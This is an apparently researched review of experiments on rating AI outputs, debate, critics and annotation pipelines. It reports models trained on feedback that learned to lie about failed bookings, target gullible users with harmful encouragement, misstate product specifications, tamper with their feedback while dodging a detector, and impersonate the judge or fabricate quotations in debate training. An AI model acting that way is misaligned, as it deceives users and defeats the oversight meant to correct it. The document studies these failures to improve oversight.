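Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much using separate judges helped. The original labelers could have judged the trained model's answers too. If wrong answers had fooled them more often than the separate judges, the difference would measure how much separating the roles helps. A third group with unlimited time would show how many of the remaining errors come from haste.

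More recent experiments show that models trained to win over simulated raters can also win over real people. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two models with 8 billion parameters to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people who compared two versions of each text, and the model learned from the version most of them preferred. In sales, the simulated customers chose one trained model's pitches over the original model's 55.9% of the time, and real people, who had no part in the training, chose them 56.2% of the time.

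The share of that model's pitches that misrepresented the product rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%, so most of its advantage must have come from something other than deception. Harmful content increased in most of El and Zou's comparisons, but usually from a low base. The largest relative increase, 189%, was in social media disinformation, which rose from 1.7% to 4.8% of one model's posts, while the other model's rate fell. El and Zou asked real people which product they would rather buy. To find out whether training on one audience's approval misleads another, they would also have to ask whether people believed the false claims.

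*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes training for persuasion itself rather than approval, using a reward model that learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's political beliefs would move. Training designed to increase persuasiveness worked, sometimes substantially. The reward model's input included the conversation up to that point, so its predictions could reflect what sort of person was talking as well as what persuades people in general.

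### Telling users apart

A weakness that only a few people have is harder for a model to exploit, because the model must first recognize those people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model would learn to do this. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. (Carroll also worked on the critique of Wen and colleagues.)

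At first all the users rewarded bad behavior. For instance, they disliked hearing that a flight booking had failed, and the chatbot soon learned to tell them it had gone through. The researchers then made the therapy-style conversations more realistic by making only some users susceptible. Each conversation began with background suggesting either that the user was gullible or dependent on the chatbot, or that they made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else suitable advice. It still did so when the background distinguished susceptible users in some way other than describing them as gullible. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no change from the original model.

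A simplified calculation shows why it can be enough for 2% of users to be susceptible. Suppose these users approve only of harmful encouragement and everyone else approves only of sound advice. A chatbot that can't tell them apart does best by giving everyone sound advice, which gets approval 98% of the time. If the background always reveals who is susceptible, the chatbot can get approval every time by giving those users harmful encouragement and everyone else sound advice. Only the harmful answer earns reward in conversations with susceptible users, however rare they are.

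An unreliable clue makes targeting harder. Suppose 90% of susceptible users mention being lonely, and so do 5% of the others. Only 27% of the people who mention it are then susceptible, so encouraging them all would lose more approval than it gained. If just 1% of the others mention it, the share is

0.02 × 0.90 / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.01) = 65%,

and targeting pays. With 2% of users susceptible, the clue has to be more than 49 times as common among them as among everyone else. The simulated backgrounds, which an AI model had written to fit each type, made this easy. A real user's opening message rarely gives away so much, though a chatbot that remembers months of conversation may have enough to go on. The 2% figure shows that targeting is possible, but it isn't an estimate of how many vulnerable users a real product needs before its model starts to target them.

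If a randomly chosen stranger rates each conversation instead, the background still identifies the susceptible user, but the rater has a 2% chance of being susceptible regardless of that background. Harmful encouragement then gets the lower rating 98% of the time, so training doesn't favor it. Williams and colleagues make the same point about paid annotators, except those who rate their own conversations, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did for HH-RLHF.

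Williams and colleagues added a separate automated judge, GPT-4o-mini, which vetoed conversations it considered harmful. In most versions the chatbot didn't train on the vetoed conversations, and in one it trained on them as examples of what to avoid. This often helped, but no version of the judge was reliably best. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of their trips, which was harder for the judge to recognize as harmful. In every version, the users' ratings still determined what to reward among the conversations the judge let through. The experiment didn't test replacing the users with independent raters. A fuller test of separation would have such raters score the same conversations, with and without the user's background. It would also need real people, since every user was simulated.

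Models trained with biased users can become less honest in other settings too. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on conversations with a mix of ordinary and biased simulated users. When 10% of the users were biased, the models became less honest on general tests of honesty under pressure, which involved no biased users. Here too, the simulated users both took part in the conversations and supplied the feedback. If people outside the conversations had rated them instead, the experiment could have shown whether the models became less honest because of what the biased users said or how they rated.

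Companies have reported related problems with feedback from real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that Meta researchers trained to predict which answers would get a "Love" reaction. The paper reports that it predicted positive feedback well, but that optimizing for it led to reward hacking, meaning that the model being trained found ways to score well without giving better answers. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes improving chatbots already in use, reports that its team decided against training directly on predicted thumbs-ups. Users tended to click at the end of a conversation, when they were saying thank you or good night, so the reward model favored pleasantries. It also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had sounded earlier and too little to the answer it was scoring. In a small study, its predictions had agreed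 well with the team's ordinary reward model about which chatbots were better, but that did not make them safe to optimize, and the team now uses them only to help rank candidate answers.

### Rating an action the model didn't take

If the user has to be the rater, a company can still change what the user rates. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposed that an AI system carry out one action and receive feedback on another. The proposal was aimed mainly at systems that might tamper with their own feedback, but it also applies to a chatbot that puts its user in a generous mood.

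The system draws two actions, *a* and *k*, independently from its current policy, which is its set of probabilities for the possible actions. It carries out *a*. The rater scores *k*, and training makes *k* more or less likely depending on the score. Suppose that carrying out *a* shifts whatever the rater scores next by an amount *c*(*a*). Then

score of *k* = δ(*k*) + *c*(*a*),

where δ(*k*) is what the rater would have thought of *k* without the influence. Because the system drew the two actions independently, *c*(*a*) has the same average for every *k*. It raises all scores alike, so on average it doesn't affect which actions training favors. In ordinary training *a* and *k* are the same action, and an action that inflates the rater's score gets the benefit.

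For example, a chatbot gives an honest reply half the time and a flattering one the other half. Uninfluenced, the rater would score honesty 1 and flattery 0, but hearing flattery adds 3 to the rater's next score. In ordinary training, flattery therefore scores 3 and honesty 1. With decoupled approval, half of all scores get the extra 3 regardless of which reply the rater is scoring, so honesty averages 2.5 and flattery 1.5, which preserves the true one-point difference.

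The proof assumes that the influence is the same whichever action the rater scores, an assumption Uesato and colleagues consider too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise scores only for similar actions. Persuasion often works this way. A chatbot that convinces someone that antibiotics cure colds raises that person's opinion of other answers that recommend antibiotics and lowers their opinion of answers that don't.

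In the example, suppose hearing flattery adds 3 to the rater's score only when the rater is scoring flattery. Flattery's average score is then 3 times the probability that the chatbot has just flattered the rater, so flattery scores higher than honesty once the chatbot flatters more than a third of the time. Below that level, training still discourages flattery. Uesato and colleagues likewise suspect that some protection remains while such actions are rare, but they leave the proof to future work.

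"Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval" tested decoupled approval in a simulated 3D room where an agent collected apples. The feedback sent to the agent was stored as the distance between two blocks in the room, so the agent could change the feedback by pushing the blocks.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score on the real task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
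| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from switching to approval feedback, which is given for one action at a time and gives the agent no reason to set up later chances to tamper. Decoupling then cut tampering from 18% to 6%, and from 26% to 12% with a different learning algorithm. Adding a tampering detector to ordinary training didn't help, because the agent learned to nudge the blocks in ways the detector missed. It tampered in 84% of episodes.

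A trained network supplied the approval in these experiments, so no person took part. When people rate text, there is a further difficulty, because a rater has to read *k* to score it, and reading it can itself persuade them. Decoupled approval separates the actions but keeps the same rater. A stranger who scored *k* without having seen *a* would be free of *a*'s influence, including the self-aggrandizing kind. To learn whether this matters in practice, an experimenter could have both the user and a stranger rate the unsent answer, then compare their scores after honest and manipulative conversations.

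### Rating after the consequences

A person who rates advice right after receiving it has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice can distort that guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let the rater see an outcome first. In their main test, a shopper with a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, asks a chatbot about three products. Only the chatbot can see the specifications. In ordinary training, the shopper rates the chat as soon as it ends. In their alternative, hindsight simulation, an AI model simulates what happens after the purchase, and the shopper rates the chat once they know whether the product met the requirement.

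Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful. Liang and colleagues argue that simulated ones work even if they aren't very accurate, as long as the simulator doesn't rely on what the chatbot said. The chatbot can still influence what the shopper buys, but it can't make a disappointing product look better by exaggerating.

The chatbots in the experiment were small Llama models, and a larger one played the shopper, rater and simulator. True utility was 0 if the shopper bought nothing, −1 if the product didn't meet the requirement, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while utility fell below zero. It had learned, for example, to claim 8K resolution for televisions that didn't have it. When it was trained on ratings given with hindsight, satisfaction and utility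 rose together.

Two hundred people then shopped with one chatbot or the other.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most relevant to role separation. The people who gave these ratings had no part in the training, yet they rated the two chatbots almost equally right after the chat. Hiring new people to rate at that point would not have exposed the worse chatbot. Like the simulated shopper, the raters did not yet know the outcome, and learning it helped them tell the chatbots apart. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), a follow-up study of the models trained on immediate ratings, reports that they became systematically more indifferent to the truth.

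Hindsight helps less when the outcome is weak evidence about the quality of the advice. Someone who takes antibiotics for a cold on a chatbot's advice will usually feel better within a week, as they would have anyway, and may then rate the chatbot even more highly. A simulator that models antibiotics as curing colds could make the same mistake.

In these experiments, the rater was always the shopper who had talked to the chatbot. Having both shoppers and strangers rate the same chats, before and after the outcome, would show how much changing the rater and changing the timing each contribute. A stranger may be less swayed by a friendly sales pitch, but neither the stranger nor the shopper can tell whether the television has 8K resolution without seeing the specifications.

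## Experiments with judges who rely on AI arguments

Neither the shopper nor a stranger could see the televisions' specifications, but a second AI system that could see them could have pointed out a false claim. Debate experiments test whether such corrections help when a person or a weaker AI model has to choose an answer by weighing arguments from parties who know more or reason better.

Most of these experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. The judge can usually question the adviser before deciding. Debate adds an opponent, but both methods give arguing and judging to different parties, so if judges do better with debate, the separation of those two roles can't be the reason.

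### One adviser or two debaters

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 19 people at New York University, 12 of them from its student debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Each question was about a science fiction story and had two possible answers. The debaters could read the story and quote short passages from it, while the judge saw only their arguments and quotations. With human debaters, judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Because some questions were faulty, the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5%.

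Judges in debates did better than judges in consultancies even though they saw less of the story, 3.5% against 5.8%. Consultancies revealed more because they took more rounds and a consultant could write and quote twice as much per turn as a debater. But judges in consultancies were missing the evidence for the other side. In 52% of their mistaken verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent has an incentive to quote that evidence without being asked.

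When GPT-4 did the arguing, having an opponent made no detectable difference to judges' accuracy, which was 78% in debates and 80% in consultancies. This was apparently because GPT-4 was a poor liar. In consultancies, judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. Dishonest human consultants, by contrast, fooled their judges 40% of the time.

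In 2024, Khan, Hughes and colleagues had language models argue about passages the judges could not see, and found that debate helped both human and AI judges. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that judges in that study agreed more with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate. If that pattern continues, having an opponent challenge the consultant will become more useful as models improve.

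Consultancy is a deliberately harsh comparison, because few companies would train a model that is wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues' figures imply that judges accepted about 88% of right answers from human consultants and 40% of wrong ones. If judges kept to those rates with an adviser who is right with probability *q*, their accuracy would be

0.88*q* + 0.60(1 − *q*).

Overall accuracy is 74% for *q* = 0.5 and 85% for *q* = 0.9, so a fairly reliable adviser would match debate on this measure. But the judge would still approve 40% of the adviser's wrong answers, and training can exploit those approvals no matter how rare they are at first.

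### When nothing is hidden

In 2024 Kenton and others tested weaker AI models as judges of stronger ones on mathematics, code, logic and questions involving images. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that these judges, like those in Michael's and Khan's experiments, were more accurate with debate than with a consultant who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. But when the debaters had no material hidden from the judge, debate didn't consistently beat asking the judge directly.

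It is cheaper to have one model criticize another's work. OpenAI researchers tried this in 2024 with critics that pointed out bugs in AI-written code to human raters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) says that such critiques help people find flaws, but that the critics sometimes report problems that don't exist.

Elasky and colleagues tested critics with AI judges on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A strong model wrote an answer, the same model acting as critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged the answer. The judge could see the whole problem, and no model had to defend an assigned position. In the comparison condition, the strong model argued for its own answer without a critic.

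Judges were scored by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. In the three pairs that improved, judges approved wrong answers 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before.

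The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one unsuccessful pair, adding the critic reduced how often the judge worked through the problem itself, from 67–82% of its correct verdicts to 16–31%. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but a company could test whether both conditions hold before relying on a critic.

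A judge can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) collected long solutions in which experts had verified the reasoning or identified the mistakes. They asked AI models whether each solution was flawed and, if so, where. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at detecting that a solution was flawed but worse at identifying the error. The hardest items were arguments that reached the right verdict on a program without identifying its actual bug. The best model correctly identified the flaw in 40% of these arguments and human experts in 26%, though the experts often disagreed with one another.

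*FindTheFlaws* exposes a weakness in the usual accuracy figures, though it didn't test debate. If a critic invents a bug in a program whose real bug is a different one, and the judge rejects the program, the verdict counts as correct. Training would then reward the critic for inventing the bug.

### Training with a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. They had an answer key but used it only to measure the results. In the ordinary version, the solver's reward was the share of eight judgments in its favor. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was the remaining share.

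Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. The solver had learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its answers contained them 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level, and the judge remained reliable for much longer. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

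The two-point gain matters less than the fact that accuracy didn't collapse, because a company with no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training.

The critic exploited the judge too. In early runs it wrote increasingly long critiques and won on almost every problem, until Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to at most 150 words. Some versions of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it had largely stopped doing so by the end of training because conceding earned no reward. Against a weaker judge, it made up quotations from the solver. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training probably leads to exploiting the judge by default unless the rules restrict the players. In a similar experiment by Wells and others, also from 2026, accuracy rose while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

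### Judges who expect the model to be right

Michael and colleagues' judges had no opinion about the stories before the arguments began, whereas someone checking a capable model's work usually starts out thinking the model is probably right. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) examined how this expectation affects oversight. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favor information that supports what one already believes.

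Recchia and colleagues first reexamined an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and others, in which people who could chat with a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. People seemed to have caught the model's mistakes by cross-examining it. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed 399 attempts at multiple-choice knowledge questions and found that people who answered correctly had sent fewer messages on average (4.5 against 5.6), and that accuracy was highest when people sent none. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model, but not in a reading task about long stories, where people had no prior knowledge to rely on.

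Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. Someone who knows 40% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest would score 55% alone. If the model is right 60% of the time on every kind of question, accepting its answers instead of guessing raises the score to 40% + 60% × 60% = 76%. That beats both the person and the model, even if the person never detects an error in the model's reasoning. The combination no longer beats the model once the model knows everything the person knows. The reanalysis doesn't prove that this happened, since harder questions may also have led to longer conversations.

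In a preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They could all chat with GPT-3.5, and half of them first read AI-written arguments for both answers. Those who read the arguments ended up 73% accurate, compared with 69% for the others, but the arguments had no significant overall benefit. GPT-3.5 got three of the four questions (75%) right when asked directly.

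The arguments did help on the questions the model got wrong, where oversight is most needed. But this finding came from an exploratory analysis, and the extended version of the paper reports that people who read both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities. Some of the successes on these questions needed little skepticism. People were right despite the model's initial wrong answer in 72 conversations, and in 20 of these the model argued for the correct answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people caught the model contradicting itself or pieced together the answer by questioning it in different ways.

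The main experiment gave people more time and let them use outside sources. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 British freelancers, who each answered 48 questions in the same four fields over several weeks. For each question, they gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer and argument, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. They knew that GPT-4 was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time." Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

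The guidance didn't help: people who received it were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, while always accepting GPT-4's answer would have scored 75%. In the first wave of 67 participants, those with guidance did slightly but significantly worse. Experts reviewed the guidance for the twelve questions GPT-4 had got wrong and judged only 39% of its suggestions likely to lead a nonexpert toward the right answer.

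After doing their own research, people became more confident in both right and wrong answers from GPT-4, though the increase was smaller for wrong ones. Their explanations suggest that many treated finding nothing against an answer as support for it. One participant, unable to settle a legal question, leaned toward GPT-4 because "more often than not, AI is correct." That is reasonable for a person trying to answer a question, but it makes a poor training signal because it rewards the model for its reputation rather than for the answer it gave.

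### When every judge leans the same way

The freelancers reached their verdicts separately, and role separation would not have changed what they had in common. Suppose each such judge accepts 90% of the model's right answers and 75% of its wrong ones. If the model is right 75% of the time, each judge is right 74% of the time, about what Recchia and colleagues observed. If eleven of these judges vote without conferring, the majority accepts nearly every right answer and 97% of the wrong ones. The panel therefore catches only 3% of the model's mistakes, compared with 25% for a single judge, even though overall accuracy rises to 76%.

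These rates are invented and are based on the assumption that all wrong answers are equally convincing, but in general, voting strengthens whichever way most judges lean. A company that measured only overall accuracy would conclude that the panel was an improvement.

Hiding the model's answer until judges have done their own research might weaken their tendency to trust it. Recchia and colleagues warn that this may not remove the tendency, because judges can often guess what a capable model would say. For example, someone asked to check whether a model is telling the truth about its own goals may trust it because it has been right about everything else.

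Their results cover simple forms of help, not multi-round debate. They also say they know of no published test with human judges in which any oversight method beat simply showing people a leading model's own answer and argument.

### Judges with opinions of their own

Two experiments with fuller debates selected judges by their existing beliefs or measured those beliefs first. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* by Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), 68 people judged factual claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were skeptical of those views. GPT-4o argued with access to reference sources in 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

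In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) divided 507 people among five conditions. The questions were about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. Claude Opus 4.5 made the arguments and had no privileged sources.

| Judges | Lone adviser, before and after | Debate, before and after |
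|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream views | 63.4% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 71.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, skeptical views | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

Debate improved accuracy in every row. The final difference between debate and the lone adviser is clear for judges with mainstream views but could be chance for skeptics. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the debate group happened to start below 50%, so it had more room to improve. With roughly 100 people per condition, the final nine-point difference could also be chance.

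Among mainstream judges, debate mostly protected views that were already correct. Judges switched from a right judgment to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with a lone adviser (consultancy) and 8.6% of sessions with debate. When the adviser shared the judge's mistake, only 19% of judges corrected themselves. A sycophantic model creates this same situation, and consultancy has no opponent with a reason to challenge it.

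Rahman and colleagues' skeptics were right about 62% of the individual claims before any debate, so the group was not uniformly wrong. The experiment shows that debate can help people with strong opinions, but it is weaker evidence that debate helps on questions nearly everyone gets wrong.

Carro and colleagues also combined the verdicts of several people after a debate. Simple voting was right 62.5% of the time, and voting weighted by confidence was right 65.3% of the time. Individual verdicts in the same data were right about 61% of the time, so most of the improvement over people's initial beliefs came from the debate rather than from pooling. Discussing the question in a group after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

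Results for AI judges were less consistent. With no assigned belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also formed panels from copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and instructed some copies to hold a false belief. Panels of seven judges did no better than panels of three, and requiring three judges to agree lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%.

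In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models and personas, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised the panel's accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Because these panels varied both models and personas, it isn't clear which change helped.

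Some weaknesses in judges don't depend on their opinions. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged one AI-written debate about a detective story with a known culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a style of argument designed to sway judges, while the facts of the story stayed the same. This moved verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was right. The researchers had kept only debates in which the style had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the figure measures how susceptible judges are to these styles, not how often trained debaters would use them.

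Nobody had tailored the style to individual judges, so a new judge would have been about as easy to sway, on average, as the one they replaced. Training judges to recognize manipulation might help more than replacing them. The 30% of judges who could say which side had used the manipulative style chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges, although those who recognized it may already have been more careful.

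Liu and colleagues found a larger difference by speaking order. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the truthful side spoke first in two of the four stories and second in the other two, so the difference may come partly from the stories.

### Separate roles, extra information and opposed incentives

Having one party argue and another judge seems to add little by itself. In the table, people with a lone adviser were about as accurate as before, or less accurate, except for the skeptics. This is partly because those advisers were wrong half the time. In Recchia and colleagues' preliminary experiment, where the adviser was right three quarters of the time, people's accuracy rose from 56% to about 70%. They gained information from the model but didn't manage to correct it, and they would have done better by always accepting its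 answer.

Debate's advantage in Khan's experiments was smaller when judges could read the passage themselves, which suggests that debaters had helped partly by supplying evidence from it. Access to extra information can't explain the whole advantage, since Elasky and colleagues' critics improved verdicts on problems that the judge could see in full.

Their experiment also helps to distinguish the effect of an independent check from the effect of a contest. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant doubled the amount of argument but didn't close the gap with debate. A critic that was free to agree did improve verdicts. Nearly all the benefit came from its first statement, and full debates with rebuttals led to the same verdict 94–99% of the time. It may therefore be enough, when judging a finished answer, to ask someone capable whether the answer is right before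 anyone asks them to defend it.

Opposed incentives matter more in training. Kenton and colleagues found that critics that stayed fixed while the solver learned did no better than having no critic. Showing the judge two solutions side by side did worse, because the solver learned to exploit the comparison faster than it had exploited verdicts on single answers. The judge stayed reliable only when the critic learned alongside the solver and gained whatever the solver lost.

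A solver can learn what a fixed critic misses. A critic rewarded for each new mistake it finds has a reason to keep looking, but it gets the same reward for a false objection that the judge believes. Kenton and colleagues tested this by rewarding a critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict, whichever side that verdict favored. The critic could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it was slow to learn how to persuade the judge of what it had found.

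## How annotation companies assign the jobs

Researchers running a debate experiment can decide who argues, who judges and what each of them sees. A company buying hundreds of thousands of ratings also has to consider speed, cost and whether the workers are doing the work at all. Judging by developers' papers and press reports, these concerns influence who gets which job far more than any fear of a model exploiting its raters.

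### Four published pipelines

Ouyang and colleagues hired InstructGPT's contractors through Upwork and the annotation company Scale AI. The same contractors produced the training data and rated the finished models, so a model that had learned to exploit their weaknesses would have done well in the final ratings.

OpenAI also hired a separate set of labelers who had produced no training data. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original team did. They had not taken the screening test, yet they agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, against 72.6% for the original team. Because both groups came from the same vendors, this check could show whether the model had learned the habits of the 40 original labelers, but probably not whether it had learned what labelers in general tend to miss.

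Crowdworkers for HH-RLHF wrote messages and chose between answers to them. Bai and colleagues vetted these workers by spot-checking their writing rather than their choices, because writing was easier to check and they guessed that good writers would also be better judges of answers. At the time, about 20 workers accounted for some 80% of the data. The researchers later labeled about 320 of the comparisons themselves and agreed with the crowdworkers only 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

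*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes two arrangements DeepMind used for its chatbot Sparrow. In the preference task, a rater read an unfinished dialogue and chose the best of several ways to continue it. A model wrote the user's lines as well as the chatbot's, so none of the rater's own beliefs were at stake. In the other task, the rater received a rule, such as one against offering financial advice, tried to talk the chatbot into breaking it, and then decided whether it had. Here the prompt writer was also the judge, but the usual temptation was reversed, because someone who has just spent a conversation trying to make a chatbot fail has some reason to conclude that it did.

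Dividing the tasks seems to have made Sparrow's training less effective. Sparrow got better at following most of its rules, but not the ones against giving medical or legal advice, insulting people or stereotyping them. Glaese and colleagues suggest several causes, including a shortage of data on these rules and preference raters who had never done the rule task, many of whom may have chosen rule-breaking answers without knowing it. If so, their choices were undoing what the other raters were trying to teach.

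Before they saw any answers, Sparrow's preference raters also had to say whether the question called for a web search. Withholding the answers until then kept them from swaying this judgment, and it took one extra click and no extra people.

NVIDIA separated the jobs furthest. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) took its prompts from public logs of chatbot conversations and its answers from 17 models. Three to five annotators independently compared each pair of answers on a scale from −3 to 3 and gave a short reason. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part. NVIDIA encouraged them to check facts online but barred them from using language models.

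An automatic filter then kept the three most similar ratings of each example and discarded the example if those three were more than two points apart. The remaining ratings agree closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to the filter. The filter is good at removing one careless annotator, but it can also remove careful ones. Suppose three of five annotators are fooled by a persuasive wrong answer and rate it 2 points better than the correct one, while the other two rate the correct answer 2 points better. The filter keeps the three mistaken ratings. The average of all five would have favored the wrong answer by only 0.4, which rounds to a tie, and the example would have been left out of reward model training because NVIDIA excludes ties.

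| | InstructGPT | HH-RLHF | Sparrow | HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt writer | Mostly customers, some contractors | The labeler | A model in one task, the labeler in the other | Chatbot users, through public logs |
| Demonstrator | The contractor team, given only the prompt | None, apart from sample dialogues | None, apart from a sample dialogue | None |
| Labeler | The same contractor team | The prompt writer | Paid raters | Three to five annotators per example |
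| Judge | None, but a screening test beforehand | None, but spot-checks of workers' writing | None, but comprehension checks | A filter applied to the ratings |
| What the labeler could see | The prompt and all the answers, but not what the user had in mind | The whole conversation, having written half of it | The dialogue, the possible replies and any web evidence | Both answers and the conversation, with earlier chatbot answers replaced |

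None of the four routinely had a second person judge a labeler's choice. Where the prompt writer and the labeler were different people, the reason was usually practical. OpenAI's customers were already sending prompts, and NVIDIA could download a million conversations for free.

The companies that manage annotators can influence a dataset even when it has thousands of annotators. In the parts of HelpSteer3 that Scale AI handled, annotators usually found one answer clearly better. In the multilingual part, which a company called Translated handled, verdicts clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgments, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier.

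### Graders who don't know whose work they are grading

OpenAI came closer to full role separation in an evaluation, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which tests how well models do professional work in 44 occupations. An experienced professional writes a request based on something they have done in their job and produces the finished work, such as a spreadsheet or a legal memo. Other experts review each task at least three times (five on average), and the tasks change in response to their comments. Additional experts from the same occupation then compare the professional's work with a model's, without being told which is which.

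The person who set the task doesn't grade it, and the grader isn't told who wrote the work, so can't defer to the author. The blinding is imperfect because OpenAI removed models' names from the files but didn't change the style, which can reveal which model wrote them. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

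Grading this way took over an hour per comparison on average. For 220 of the tasks, OpenAI collected three answers from each model and had three experts grade each answer, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. At an hour each, that is about a year of full-time work for one person, and the test covered seven models. OpenAI lists the cost as a limitation and trained an automated grader as a cheaper substitute. The automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

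A stranger can grade this work largely because the person who wrote the task spelled out what they wanted. Requests in the 220-task set come with up to 17 reference files. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that real requests are rarely so complete, and that finding out what someone needs is often part of the job. Few chatbot users will provide that much context so that someone else can rate the answer.

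### One author for the question, the answer and the criteria

Much of the work that annotation companies offered in 2025 and 2026 gives one person several jobs instead of splitting them up. Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 workers for *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers*, an article for The Verge and New York Magazine. One of them, whom he calls Katya, joined several hundred people on a project for Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers. Each worker wrote something a user might ask, then the ideal answer, then a detailed list of criteria that a good answer should meet. A single task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result.

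Workers call such a list of criteria a rubric. Dzieza explains the demand for rubrics by comparing other professions with programming. A computer can check whether code runs, so a model can learn to program by trial and error. No such check exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have spent billions of dollars paying professionals to write rubrics for such work.

Rubrics have an advantage over ordinary comparisons because someone who writes the criteria before seeing the model's answer can't be swayed by its confident tone or flattery. This protection is weaker when a project also requires a "stumper", a request that the model fails, because the writer then has to read the model's attempts. A model trained against a rubric can also still exploit whatever the writer left out.

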